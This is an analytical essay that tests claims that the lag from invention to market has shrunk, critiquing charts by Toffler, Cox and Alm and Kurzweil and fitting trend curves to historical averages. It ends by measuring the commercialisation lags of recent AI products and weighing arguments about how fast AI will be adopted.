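*December 2022 Updates* (Clancy, 2022) lists several kinds of evidence that science is getting harder, including the disruption index and how much papers and patents cite recent work. So citations may also be ageing because recent discoveries are less useful to inventors than older ones were. Inventors would then cite fewer of them, however quickly they heard about them, and the average age of cited papers would rise even if the discoveries they did use reached the market as fast as ever.

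## Judging the charts of accelerating change

Most people who believe that lags have shrunk got the idea from a popular book or a chart, rather than from patent citations or surveys of research executives. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler, a former editor of the business magazine *Fortune*, argued that change was arriving faster than people could adapt to it. He described innovation as a loop in which someone has a feasible idea, someone else puts it to practical use, it spreads through society, and its spread gives people new ideas. He said every step was getting shorter.

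### What Toffler did with Lynn's figures

Toffler relied on Lynn's twenty innovations for the step from idea to use, and reported that the average time had fallen by more than 60 per cent since the start of the century. The arithmetic is right, but he gave only the percentage and left out the Commission's warning that a few case studies could not be conclusive. His notes cite the Commission's report as well as a 1967 magazine article by Lynn, so he could have seen the warning.

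The examples that Toffler took from Lynn also raise a doubt about the study. They include integrated circuits, and Edgerton dates the pioneering firms' key patents to 1959. Yet the Commission wrote that all twenty innovations had entered commercial development by 1950. Perhaps the Commission was careless, or Lynn's article used a different set of cases. If Lynn's last group contained innovations from the late 1950s, truncation distorted the post-war average more than it would have if the Commission's dates were right.

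Toffler compared Lynn's figures with a series of famous delays. Engineers first used the geometry of Apollonius two thousand years after he worked it out. Typewriters reached the shops a century and a half after the first English patent for one, in 1714. A combine harvester of 1836 had no successor on the market until the 1930s. Most of these stories came from a 1965 paper for the same Commission by Richard Lesher and George Howick. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Technology Transfer Hearings* (1967) list both men as officials in charge of "technology utilization" at NASA, the US space agency. Their job was to get existing inventions into wider use, which gave them a good reason to collect stories of ideas that went unused for too long.

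Stories of long delays cannot show a trend, because nobody collected the quick cases from the same centuries. Some of the delays also depend on a very early start date. The typewriter's lag is 160 years if counted from the 1714 patent to 1874, when Remington put Christopher Latham Sholes's machine on sale. *The Economy at Light Speed* (Cox and Alm, 1997) credits the invention to Sholes in 1867, which makes the lag seven years.

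### Young's appliances

Toffler used a study by Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute to show how quickly products spread once they were on sale. Young measured the time from an appliance's first sale to the year its industry's production peaked. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and eight years for those introduced from 1939 to 1959, such as the electric frying pan and television. Toffler described this as a fall of more than 76 per cent.

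The earlier appliances faced a harder market than the later ones. By Cox and Alm's figures, electricity had reached only a quarter of American homes by 1919, so the makers of early appliances had to wait for more homes to be wired. They then had to sell through the Depression and a war. At the earlier group's average of 34 years, an appliance introduced in 1914 would have peaked in 1948. At the later group's average of eight years, one introduced in 1949 would have peaked in 1957, during the same post-war boom. The shorter average may therefore reflect how long before the boom each product appeared, at least as much as how readily households took to it.

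Using peak production as the end point also causes problems. A product that sells briefly and then disappears gets a very short span. One that is still growing when the researcher stops has not yet peaked, but its best year so far can be mistaken for the peak. Young wrote no later than 1969, so an appliance from 1959 had at most about ten years to reach its peak. A researcher who stopped at the end of the 1950s could have dated television's peak too early, since Americans bought more than twice as many sets a year in the 1980s as in the best year of the 1950s.

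Later writers dropped even the definition. A page on a personal website, *Scientific, technological, cultural and social innovation*, repeats the 1714 date for the typewriter patent and says vacuum cleaners and refrigerators took thirty to forty years to reach peak production. It then compares them with CD players and video recorders, which "swept through society in a mere ten years". The older figures run to peak production and the newer ones to wide ownership, so the comparison does not show that the lag shortened. Cox and Alm counted from the video recorder's invention and gave a figure of 34 years.

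### From photography to the transistor

One family of charts lists the years from discovery to application. A common version gives photography 112 years (1727 to 1839), the telephone 56 (1820 to 1876), radio 35 (1867 to 1902), radar 15 (1925 to 1940), television 12 (1922 to 1934), the atomic bomb 6 (1939 to 1945) and the transistor 5 (1948 to 1953). The French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber included this version in his 1967 bestseller *The American Challenge*, which is also in Toffler's bibliography. Its history before then is obscure. It usually appears without a source, and there is no way to check who picked the cases or by what rule.

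The list starts counting at different stages of invention. It dates photography from 1727, when Johann Heinrich Schulze noticed that light darkens silver salts, and the telephone from 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle. Neither man had the later invention in mind. The telephone's 56 years end with Alexander Graham Bell's working device of 1876, whereas the transistor's five years begin after Bardeen and Brattain had a working device.

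Either rule can be applied to both inventions. The two lags are nearly equal if the count starts from the underlying science, at 56 years for the telephone and 53 for the transistor, whose count starts from the state of knowledge in 1900. If the count starts from the working device, the transistor was slower. It took five years, while the telephone took about one, since customers were leasing Bell's telephones in 1877.

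The choice of cases matters just as much. *How Is Science Done?*, the textbook chapter whose dates for xerography and nylon came up earlier, has 18 innovations. It allows photography 56 years (1782 to 1838), exactly half the figure in the popular list. Anyone could draw either of these charts from its table, with the innovations in order of realisation:

| A chart of shrinking lags | Years | A chart of growing lags | Years |
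|---|---|---|---|
| Photography (1838) | 56 | Medical X-rays (1896) | 0.1 |
| Zipper (1913) | 30 | Cellophane (1912) | 12 |
| Self-winding watch (1939) | 16 | Hybrid corn (1933) | 25 |
| Xerox copying (1950) | 15 | Antibiotics (1940) | 30 |
| Videotape recorder (1956) | 6 | Heart pacemaker (1960) | 32 |

The popular list, which resembles the left-hand chart, leaves out the X-ray and slow cases from the middle of the century such as the pacemaker and instant coffee (22 years, from 1934 to 1956). With all 18 innovations included, the mean lag falls from 23 years for the eight realised before 1940 to 16 for the ten realised later. Without photography, the earlier mean is 18 years and the drop is about two years, in a table whose lags range from one month to 56 years.

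### A quarter of American households

The other family of charts shows how many years passed before a quarter of Americans had a product. It goes back to "The Newer, the Faster", a chart in an essay by W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published in its annual report. Cox and Alm wanted to counter pessimism about slow economic growth. They argued that official statistics missed much of what new products do for people, and they predicted "a silent boom" that would not show up in the figures.

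The business magazine *Forbes* ran an article by Peter Brimelow called "The Silent Boom" in July 1997, and its chart found its way into other people's talks. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil printed a shorter version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book arguing that technological progress speeds up exponentially. These are the two sets of figures, in years:

| Product | Invented, according to Cox and Alm | Cox and Alm | Kurzweil |
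|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 | 46 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 35 |
| Automobile | 1886 | 55 | – |
| Airplane | 1903 | 64 | – |
| Radio | 1906 | 22 | 31 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 26 |
| Video recorder | 1952 | 34 | – |
| Microwave oven | 1953 | 30 | – |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 13 |
| Internet or Web | 1991 | 7 | 7 |

Kurzweil's seven figures fall with each later invention, but Cox and Alm's eleven do not. In Cox and Alm's chart, the automobile and the airplane took longer than the older telephone, and the video recorder and the microwave took longer than radio and television. All four are missing from Kurzweil's chart. Even without them, Cox and Alm's figure for radio would have broken the pattern, because at 22 years it is shorter than television's. Kurzweil dates radio from 1897 instead of 1906, which gives 31 years. Both counts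 end in 1928, so the earlier start accounts for all nine extra years.

Even the longer chart has weaknesses. It shows the Internet taking seven years from 1991, which runs to 1998, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *1996 Annual Report* (1997) came out on 19 March 1997, so the figure was a forecast. The forecast proved about right, as a government survey in December 1998 found about 26 per cent of households online. Truncation also affects the bottom of the chart. A product invented in 1983 could appear only if it took 14 years or less to spread, and the mobile phone took 13.

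The chart therefore omits slow products from recent decades. Bell Laboratories made its solar cell in 1954, around the date the chart gives for the microwave, and solar panels are still far from reaching a quarter of American homes more than seventy years later. AT&T offered customers a video telephone in 1970, but hardly anyone wanted it. A fair chart would include such products as censored cases, meaning products that had not reached the threshold when the data ended.

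The end point also varies between products. Cox and Alm explain in a footnote that most of the figures count households, but three do not. For the automobile, they divided the number of vehicles by the number of people aged 16 and over. If a typical household has two such people, and car-owning households have one car each, a quarter on this measure means half of all households, so the car appears to have spread more slowly than it would if they had counted households. For mobile phones, they divided by the number of registered cars, which makes a quarter easier to reach than dividing by the number of adults would, as long as adults outnumber cars. For air travel, they used miles flown per person relative to 1996, so the airplane's 64 years do not measure the spread of ownership.

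### How much of the fall comes before the first sale?

These charts start at the invention, so each figure combines the innovation lag with the first part of diffusion. Separating the two gives a different result. The table below keeps Cox and Alm's start and finish dates and adds the date of first sale. For television, that date is 1939, when the Dumont set went on sale. The video recorder's date comes from Gross and colleagues, and radio's is the start of regular public broadcasting. For the last three products, the table uses Cox and Alm's start date as the date of first sale.

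| Product | Invention | First sale or service | A quarter reached | Years before first sale | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1906 | 1920 | 1928 | 14 | 8 |
| Television | 1926 | 1939 | 1952 | 13 | 13 |
| Video recorder | 1952 | 1975 | 1986 | 23 | 11 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 1975 | 1991 | 0 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 1983 | 1996 | 0 | 13 |
| Internet or Web | 1991 | 1991 | 1998 | 0 | 7 |

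Once on sale, the newer of these six technologies did not spread faster. The first three took an average of about 11 years to reach a quarter of the population and the last three took 12, even though the first group includes television, whose 13 years included a war. All of the apparent acceleration since radio comes from the number of years before the first sale, which drops to zero.

The chart's innovation lags drop to zero after 1975 because Cox and Alm dated the invention of the recent products at or near their launch. Gross and colleagues date the mobile phone's invention to 1970 and its commercial introduction to 13 years later. Counted from 1970, the mobile phone took 26 years to reach a quarter of the population, the same as television. The Internet's forerunner, the US government's ARPANET, made its first connection in 1969. Counted from that date, the Internet took 29 years, longer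 than either radio or television. The drop in the chart therefore mainly reflects a change in the kind of event that counted as an invention.

The products from before 1906 remain slow however they are counted. The telephone took about 34 years from its first customers, and the car, on its unfavourable measure, took at least 33 from the Model T. Wires had to reach people before telephones were much use, and roads had to reach them before cars were.

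Cox and Alm saw that the video recorder and the microwave did not fit the trend, and attributed their later spread to falling chip prices. Fewer than 1 per cent of households had either product in 1971, when the microprocessor appeared, but a quarter had each by 1986, 15 years later. The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson explains the video recorder in much the same way in *Diffusion of New Technologies*, a post on the blog synthesis that discusses the *Forbes* chart. The explanation is convincing, but counting from 1971 is unfair because it gives a later starting date to these two late products and not to the early ones. Counted from about 1 per cent of homes, radio reached a quarter in roughly five years during the 1920s, and television did so even faster around 1950.

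Carlson thought there were too few data to draw firm conclusions about how these lags had changed, but speculated that they were shortening. The post separates two kinds of speed-up that the charts combine but that would have different causes. Products may begin to spread sooner after they are introduced, or they may spread more quickly once they have begun. American factories took nearly two decades after the first electric motors to get 5 per cent of the way to full adoption, and another two decades to get halfway.

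### Studies of diffusion speed

Christophe Van den Bulte, a marketing researcher, measured the climb for 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996 (*New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, 2000). He fitted each product's ownership to a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. One number, *s*, sets how steep the curve is, and it fixes the time a product needs to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling:

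time = ln 81 / s ≈ 4.4 / s

A product that reached 5 per cent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to make that climb, while one that reached 5 per cent in 1980 took an estimated 6.9 years. Diffusion speed therefore doubled in 34 years, a rise of about 2 per cent a year. This is much better evidence than the charts, because it covers one broad type of product and uses the same method throughout.

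Van den Bulte then looked for causes of the increase. Households had more money to spend, the population had changed, and so had the products. Later products included video recorders and personal computers, which had competing technical standards and spread faster than most once adoption was under way. After he allowed for these differences and for unemployment, no trend remained. Households did take up new products faster, but there was no sign that people had become quicker to adopt a given product at a given income. The measure also leaves out everything before the climb in adoption, so it cannot show whether inventions reached the market any sooner.

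Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimates when 15 technologies arrived in each of 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention, and the wait was shorter for newer technologies. Most of this wait is usually the time a technology takes to reach other countries after it has gone on sale somewhere. Better trade or communications could therefore cut the wait sharply without changing the innovation lag in the country of origin.

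In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri went on to separate when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people use it. They found that over two centuries the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed a lot, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. Diffusion will therefore appear to be speeding up and converging across countries if it is dated from each country's first few users, but it may not if it is dated from wide use.

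### Edgerton's objection

The historian David Edgerton rejects the broader claim that technological change as a whole keeps accelerating. In his view, no existing measure can establish that the rate of invention is always rising, and the imperfect measures available give reason for caution. Americans received between 30,000 and 50,000 US patents a year from 1910 to 1990, although the population and the economy grew enormously. The number rose to about 80,000 by the start of the twenty-first century. Economic growth in the rich countries was slower between 1913 and 1950 than before the First World War, very fast from 1950 to 1973, and slower again afterwards.

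Edgerton also finds the present unimpressive beside the two decades from 1890 to 1910, which brought X-rays, the motor car, flight, the cinema and radio. In the drug industry, the number of new compounds approved each year in the United States about doubled between the 1960s and the 1990s, while research spending grew nearly twentyfold. The microchip is the usual counterexample. Edgerton grants that its hundredfold increase in components per decade, sustained for 45 years, was unprecedented, but he argues that it cannot represent technology in general because nothing else improved at such a rate.

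This is a strong reply to Toffler, who treated the speed of travel as one of a thousand series that rose in the same way. His figures run from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 for astronauts in the 1960s, yet airline passengers today fly no faster than they did when his book came out. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that lags shortened, because they can shorten even if the rate of invention does not rise. Edgerton also calls patents a very poor indicator of invention, and a list of inventions from 1890 to 1910 relies on the same selective memory that he criticises in other historians. He makes this case in *The Shock of the Old*, which predates most of the recent progress in AI.

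### The best defence of acceleration

The case for acceleration is more careful if it rests on causes rather than on the claim that every product arrives faster than the last. Toffler proposed one cause, which is that each new machine can be combined with all the existing ones. Ten machines make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of machines. This is a reason to expect more inventions, but not obviously shorter lags, since somebody still has to find the useful combinations and develop them.

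Cheaper components are a better argument for a shorter lag. Carlson's post quotes an estimate that electricity and motor vehicles took about seven decades to fall tenfold in price, while computers took 35 years. A component that gets cheap quickly can make several stalled products commercially viable at once, as the microprocessor did for the video recorder and the microwave. Cox and Alm add that larger markets reward anyone who introduces a new product. Rising incomes, which Van den Bulte's results support as a cause, also make expensive new products affordable sooner.

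The strongest argument concerns infrastructure. Telephone companies had to run a wire to each customer, and early appliance makers depended on others to wire homes for electricity. The first users of the Web already had telephone lines, and many had computers. Much of the Internet's seven-year figure therefore depended on the 35 years that the telephone took and the 16 that the computer took. For buyers, the acceleration is real even after the dates are corrected, but it applies only to products that can run on what people already own. Solar panels, which need installers, permits and a grid connection at every house, have gained much less from the networks that let the Web spread so quickly.

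## Extrapolating the measured trend

Even if every published average is right, a forecast depends mostly on the curve chosen to extend them. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress took from Lynn average total lags of 37, 24 and 14 years, for periods centered on 1902, 1932 and 1954.5. Between the first midpoint and the last, the average total lag fell by 23 years in 52.5 years, or a little over five months per year.

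If the trend continues in a straight line, the lag shrinks by five months every year. At that rate, the remaining 14-year lag would disappear after another 32 years, in about 1986.

The usual alternative is a constant percentage decline, or exponential curve:

lag in year t = 14 × (14/37)^((t − 1954.5)/52.5)

On the measured trend, the lag falls by 1.8 per cent a year and halves every 37 years. The yearly reduction shrinks with the lag, so the curve never reaches zero. The curve gives a lag of 7.8 years for 1986 and 3.7 years for 2026.

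The midpoints are uncertain. If Lynn sorted the cases by the start of commercial development, the last row covers only 1945 to 1950, and its midpoint moves back to 1947.5. The straight line then reaches zero in 1975, and the exponential curve gives 2.6 years for 2026.

### The same arithmetic for competitor entry

Agarwal and Gort put the average wait before competitors entered a new product's market at almost 33 years at the turn of the century and 3.4 years for products of 1967 to 1986. If the hundred years in their title, 1887 to 1986, are divided into five equal groups, the first would centre near 1897 and the last near 1977. A straight line between these two averages reaches zero about 1986. A constant decline of 2.8 per cent a year gives a wait of ten months in 2026. Agarwal and Gort's own fitted trend gives nine and a half months, if its slope is a proportional rate.

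Dating the groups differently changes these results only modestly. If the first group is centred on 1900, the line reaches zero in 1985 and the exponential curve gives a lag of just over nine months for 2026. Poletti and colleagues date the last group to 1980–84, in which case the line reaches zero in 1992 and the curve gives about 13 months for 2026.

It is a coincidence that both straight lines reach zero around 1986. They describe different intervals, so neither is evidence for the other.

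### A curve with a minimum lag

A third kind of curve falls quickly at first and then levels off at a minimum:

lag = minimum + (lag in 1902 − minimum) × e^(−kt)

Here t is the number of years since 1902, and k sets how fast the excess over the minimum shrinks.

Lynn's figures for the commercial development period are the best reason to expect that the lag has a minimum. All seven of the Commission's averages for that stage, by period, market and source of funds, lie between 5 and 8 years, while those for incubation range from 9 to 30. If incubation shrank to nothing and development took as long as before, the total lag would still be 5 years or somewhat more.

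In PRC's chronology, numerically controlled machine tools took seven years to get from the feasibility contract to the first commercial tools. Those years included a contract for a prototype in 1949 and, after MIT had demonstrated the prototype, a contract with the firm Giddings & Lewis for a commercial control system in 1954. Much of this work had to happen in sequence, because nobody would order a commercial system before seeing the prototype cut metal. More money or better communications can shorten each step but cannot easily make the steps happen at the same time.

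PRC similarly thought that only a tremendous effort in many directions at once could speed up large projects much. It used a constant interval for its own forecast, although it had Lynn's 20 cases available. It expected a solar power station in orbit to need two generations of earlier systems, at 13 years each, and so forecast that development of the station would begin at the start of the twenty-first century.

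Any minimum lag probably differs between industries. *R&D Life Cycles* (Rappa 2015), a research note for the Connecticut legislature, found no average timeframe for research and development in most business sectors. The exception was medicines, which a 2006 US Government Accountability Office report said took an average of 15 years to discover, develop and review. Those 15 years include the search for the drug, so they are longer than the innovation lag. But the level at which an economy-wide average stopped falling would still depend on the share of new products that were drugs.

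The argument for a minimum doesn't apply to the time until a competitor enters. A rival can start work long before the first firm sells anything, and two firms that have spent ten years developing competing products may launch in the same month. A curve that approaches zero is therefore possible for that interval.

### What three or five averages can decide

These are the totals, in years, on four curves that all pass through Lynn's first and last averages:

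| Curve | 1932 (Lynn: 24) | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 23.9 | 0.2 | below zero |
| Constant percentage decline | 21.2 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| Minimum of 5 years | 20.5 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Minimum of 7 years | 20.1 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Only the middle average can distinguish between the curves, and the straight line fits it best. But the straight line is also the only curve that certainly failed, because by 2026 it gives a lag of minus 17 years, which would mean products went on sale before they were invented.

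The middle average is too imprecise to distinguish between the four curves anyway. If it covers seven innovations with a standard deviation of 12 years, half the mean, its standard error is about 4.5 years, and all four curves are closer than that to the average of 24 years. The curves are within four years of one another at the 1932 measurement but nearly ten years apart in 1986, for which Lynn had no data.

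A single case can also change the forecast substantially. If the post-war row covers six innovations, an extra 18 years for one of them would raise the average lag from 14 years to 17. The straight line would then reach zero in 1999, and the exponential curve would give 5.9 years for 2026 instead of 3.7.

Five averages for competitor entry would leave three to check a curve against instead of one, which is only slightly better. The first and last groups probably contain about five products each. If waits within each group follow an exponential distribution, chance alone gives the ten-month forecast for 2026 an error range of about two months to nearly four years.

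### Forecasts and later products

The straight-line extrapolations failed because lags did not vanish in 1986. The LED light, invented in 1992, took ten years to reach the market. The first drug in a new class still typically went years without a competitor. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development reviewed 40 drug classes whose first member won approval between 1998 and 2011. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, the median time until the first competitor fell from 4.7 years for classes opened in 1998–2004 to 2.3 years for those opened in 2005–11.

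The exponential curve for competitor entry predicts a wait of 1.7 years for the middle of the first period and 1.4 years for the middle of the second, so competing drugs took longer to arrive than forecast. In Poletti and colleagues' sample, which excluded medicines, the average wait for a competitor in 2004 was 171 days, less than a third of the 1.6 years the curve predicts. Someone who picks the sample after seeing the curve can therefore make its forecasts look too low or too high.

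Consumer durables provide an earlier example of a trend that did not continue. Kohli and colleagues timed 32 of them, such as refrigerators and calculators, from the last patent filed before launch to the start of substantial sales. They expected no trend and found none. The correlation between the length of the interval and the year of launch was 0.02. Grouping their products by launch date, with Lynn's periods as a guide, gives:

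| Launched | Products | Mean interval, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1908–19 | 6 | 7.3 |
| 1920–44 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 1945–64 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 1971–83 | 9 | 9.6 |

In 1965, a forecaster could have extended a straight line through the second and third averages and predicted a lag of about two and a half years for 1975. The products launched around then averaged almost four times that, with the video recorder taking 17 years and the personal computer 13.

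Lynn's exponential curve gives 9.6 years for 1975, which equals the average in the last row only by coincidence. Before 1920 the curve gives about 30 years, while the durables average 7.3, so the two series measure different things. Testing Lynn's curve requires lags measured between the start and end points Lynn used.

The data on durables don't rule out a modest decline either. With 32 products, the margin of error includes a fall of about six years between 1908 and 1983, but not a decline at Lynn's percentage rate, which would have cut the average lag from about 15 years to about 4. All 32 were successes that earlier researchers had already studied, which is another reason for caution.

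The exponential and minimum-lag curves still need a proper test on products introduced since 1986. The researcher would have to write down each curve's forecast and the rule for choosing and dating products before looking up any dates. For a sample centred on 2006, the exponential curve gives a lag of 5.4 years and the curve with a five-year minimum gives 7.6.

How many products it takes to detect a gap of 2.2 years depends on how widely lags vary. For an 80 per cent chance of telling the two forecasts apart at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the number is roughly:

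n = (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)²

The standard deviation is 5.8 years for the durables, so a test would need about 55 products. It is 16.3 years for Enos's more varied list, which raises the number to about 430. Even that many products could rule out only the particular curves drawn through Lynn's averages, because a slightly different post-war average would give a different exponential curve, which might fit the new data well.

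### Why truncated data would fit any falling curve

The test would be worthless if the sample omitted inventions that were still unsold. If lags follow an exponential distribution and their true mean has been 14 years ever since Lynn's last period, with no shortening at all, a sample drawn in 2026 and sorted by invention date would show:

| Invented | Mean lag of those on sale by 2026 | Lynn's exponential curve |
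|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| 1986 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 2016 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

For the latest inventions, the observed mean lag is about half the time left before the sample closes. It therefore falls by roughly six months with each later year of invention, towards zero in the closing year. This decline seems to confirm the curve almost perfectly, but it would seem to confirm the straight line just as well. A researcher who repeated the exercise in 2046 would find the lag about to vanish in 2046. Truncation can even push the observed average below a real minimum, as it would have done here if the lag had levelled off at five years.

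The drug figures may be an example of this. RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation, reported that nearly half of the 40 classes had three or more products on the market by 2014. If the count of rivals closed that year, a rival had 10 to 16 years to appear in the earlier classes but only 3 to 9 in the later ones. All 40 classes already had at least one rival, so any class still without one was left out. A constant mean wait of 11 years would then produce medians of about 4.6 years for the earlier classes and 2.5 for the later ones, close to the 4.7 and 2.3 that the Tufts Center found.

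Some separate evidence suggests that rival drugs came to be developed more closely together. Among the follow-on drugs in classes opened in 2005–11, 90 per cent had reached the first phase of human trials by the time the first drug won approval, compared with 66 per cent for the whole period from 1998. But a follow-on drug in a recent class could be counted only if it won approval within a few years, and most drugs that did so must already have been in trials when the first drug was approved. The number of new classes in which the first drug still had no rival would help show whether the gap narrowed, particularly if old and new classes were compared after the same number of years.

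A straight line through the two drug medians reaches zero in about 2015, roughly when the count ended. The line for competitor entry reaches zero in 1986, the last year in the title of Agarwal and Gort's paper. Truncation would make both lines reach zero at about those dates, although it probably cannot explain all of the decline Agarwal and Gort measured.

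## Applying the trend to AI

Extrapolating from the history of technology cannot settle how soon AI will transform the economy. Some people reason that AI will need decades to mature because new technologies always have. Others reason that the wait has shrunk and, for software, has almost gone. The curves fitted to past averages vary too much to decide between them, with 2026 values ranging from ten months for a rival's entry to eight years for the total lag. But AI now has enough products with known dates to measure its lag directly.

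### The argument from long lags

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, because each new method has to be turned into a product, and people and organisations then have to learn to use it. In slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each step. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters use such products to write simple apps, and software tailored closely to each person would come later, once people had changed their habits.

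Others have made similar arguments. Kapoor, in *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation*, borrows the phrase "innovation fallacy" from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a general-purpose technology affects the economy only when many sectors adopt it. A post from the technology publisher O'Reilly endorses Kapoor's essay and compares AI with electrification, the car and the internet. Google executives and researchers also wrote, in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), that putting a technology to wide use takes decades, and that AI had already taken a long time to get out of the laboratory.

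A long lag implies a long wait from today only if the lag began recently. American factories took about four decades from the first electric motors to get halfway to full electrification. If AI takes as long, it will be halfway to full adoption around 2062 counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, or around 2057 counting from the 2017 paper on the design that ChatGPT uses. It should be halfway already if we count from 1986, when researchers popularised the standard way of training neural networks.

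The late start date is more reasonable for measuring adoption by firms, because an office cannot reorganise its work around a product that does not exist yet. The early date is at least as good for measuring the time from idea to product, most of which may already have passed.

### The argument from short lags

People who expect AI to arrive quickly mostly rely on how fast recent software has spread, or on signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Hardly any of them extrapolate from Lynn's averages.

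Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that products spread faster now than they used to. They cited a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But computers were expensive, while a chatbot can be free. American adults also used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of the country's working hours in August 2024.

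Most of the dispute is settled by the choice of comparison, before any measurement. AI can be compared with the computer, or with search, as *ai is not normal technology* does. A chatbot resembles search because it runs on devices that people already own. A hospital or bank that wants to hand decisions to AI may have to change its records, staffing and legal responsibilities, which is much more like electrifying a factory. Both comparisons can be right for different uses of AI.

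Some of the disagreement is also about the word "normal". *ai is not normal technology* grants that the transformation could be slow but argues that it could still differ in kind from earlier ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* similarly objects that Narayanan seems to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that can replace people in much of their work. Someone could accept every historical lag Narayanan cites and still consider that outcome far from normal.

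The argument from faster research is more recent and implies a much shorter timeline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Both make their conclusions conditional on the trend continuing, and Mowshowitz lists several ways it might not. Neither forecast depends on the lag between an invention and its first sale.

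### Dating recent AI products

Three techniques account for many of the products that people now call AI. A transformer is a neural network that weighs every part of a text against every other part, and Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need*. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that it could produce good images. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The papers and the companies' own announcements give these dates:

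| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to web search | Paper, June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
| Transformer to paid text generation | Paper, June 2017 | OpenAI's API, June 2020 | 3 years |
| Diffusion model to image generator | Paper, June 2020 | DALL·E 2 on sale, July 2022 | 2 years 1 month |
| Reasoning model to first rival | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview, November 2024 | 69 days |

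The API, OpenAI's first commercial product, let other companies' software send text to the GPT-3 model and get text back. The first two figures are upper limits on the transformer's lag, since companies may have used the design earlier without announcing it. The code-completion tool TabNine adopted the design in July 2019, three months before Google announced its use in search.

Two to three years is short by the standards of Enos's table, in which the median lag is 8 years. But this depends on starting from the paper that made each technique work well, and a compiler could just as easily choose another event. Google's BERT, the transformer that went into its search engine, had its own paper in 2018. Going the other way, Bahdanau and colleagues described the "attention" step at the heart of the transformer in 2014, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the first diffusion model in 2015,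 and Wei and colleagues showed in January 2022 that language models do better on hard problems if they write out their steps. All of these systems learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous with a paper in *Nature* in October 1986. The lags then become:

| Product | From the model's announcement | From the earlier paper | From backpropagation |
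|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search with BERT | 1 year | 5.1 years | 33 years |
| OpenAI's API | 2 weeks | 5.8 years | 34 years |
| DALL·E 2 | 3.5 months | 7.4 years | 36 years |
| o1-preview | none | 2.6 years | 38 years |

Anyone can therefore cite the same API to argue that lags have vanished or that they are as long as ever. Lynn apparently dated the start of the electronic computer's incubation to 1929, so he would probably have favoured the last column. The three years from the transformer paper are not comparable with Lynn's 37 years for the start of the century, because the two figures cover different intervals.

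The figures in the last column are not innovation lags either. Backpropagation reached the market long before ChatGPT. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that American banks had been using their neural network, trained with backpropagation, to read cheques since June 1996. Backpropagation's lag was therefore at most about ten years, and it was in commercial use for most of the 34 years before the API.

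A fairer comparison with older products defines the invention by what the buyer gets. In November 2015, Mansimov and colleagues demonstrated a system that made pictures from typed descriptions, although the images were only 32 pixels square. Apps such as Wombo Dream were offering this service to the public by late 2021, some months before DALL·E 2. The lag was about six years, a little below Enos's median and about the same as the airplane's, if the Army's purchase of a Wright machine in 1909 counts as the first sale. One case cannot establish a trend, but this lag looks ordinary when old and new products are measured the same way.

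The lag for o1-preview is zero for another reason. OpenAI announced the model and offered it to paying customers on the same day, and did not say when it first had a working version. An outsider who treats the announcement as the invention will record no lag, as happened with the personal computer and the mobile phone in Cox and Alm's chart. Lags will appear shorter as laboratories keep more of their research secret until launch.

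These products are also famous successes, and a table made today can include an AI method from 2024 only if it reached the market within about two years. Such a table omits slower cases such as self-driving cars. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network trained by backpropagation that steered a van along a road. Waymo began charging passengers for rides in self-driving cars 29 years later, in December 2018, and still put safety drivers behind the wheel. Narayanan also uses self-driving as an example of a path that took decades. One bad decision by a car can kill a passenger, whereas a bad picture wastes a few seconds, so car developers had to reach a far higher standard before they could sell anything.

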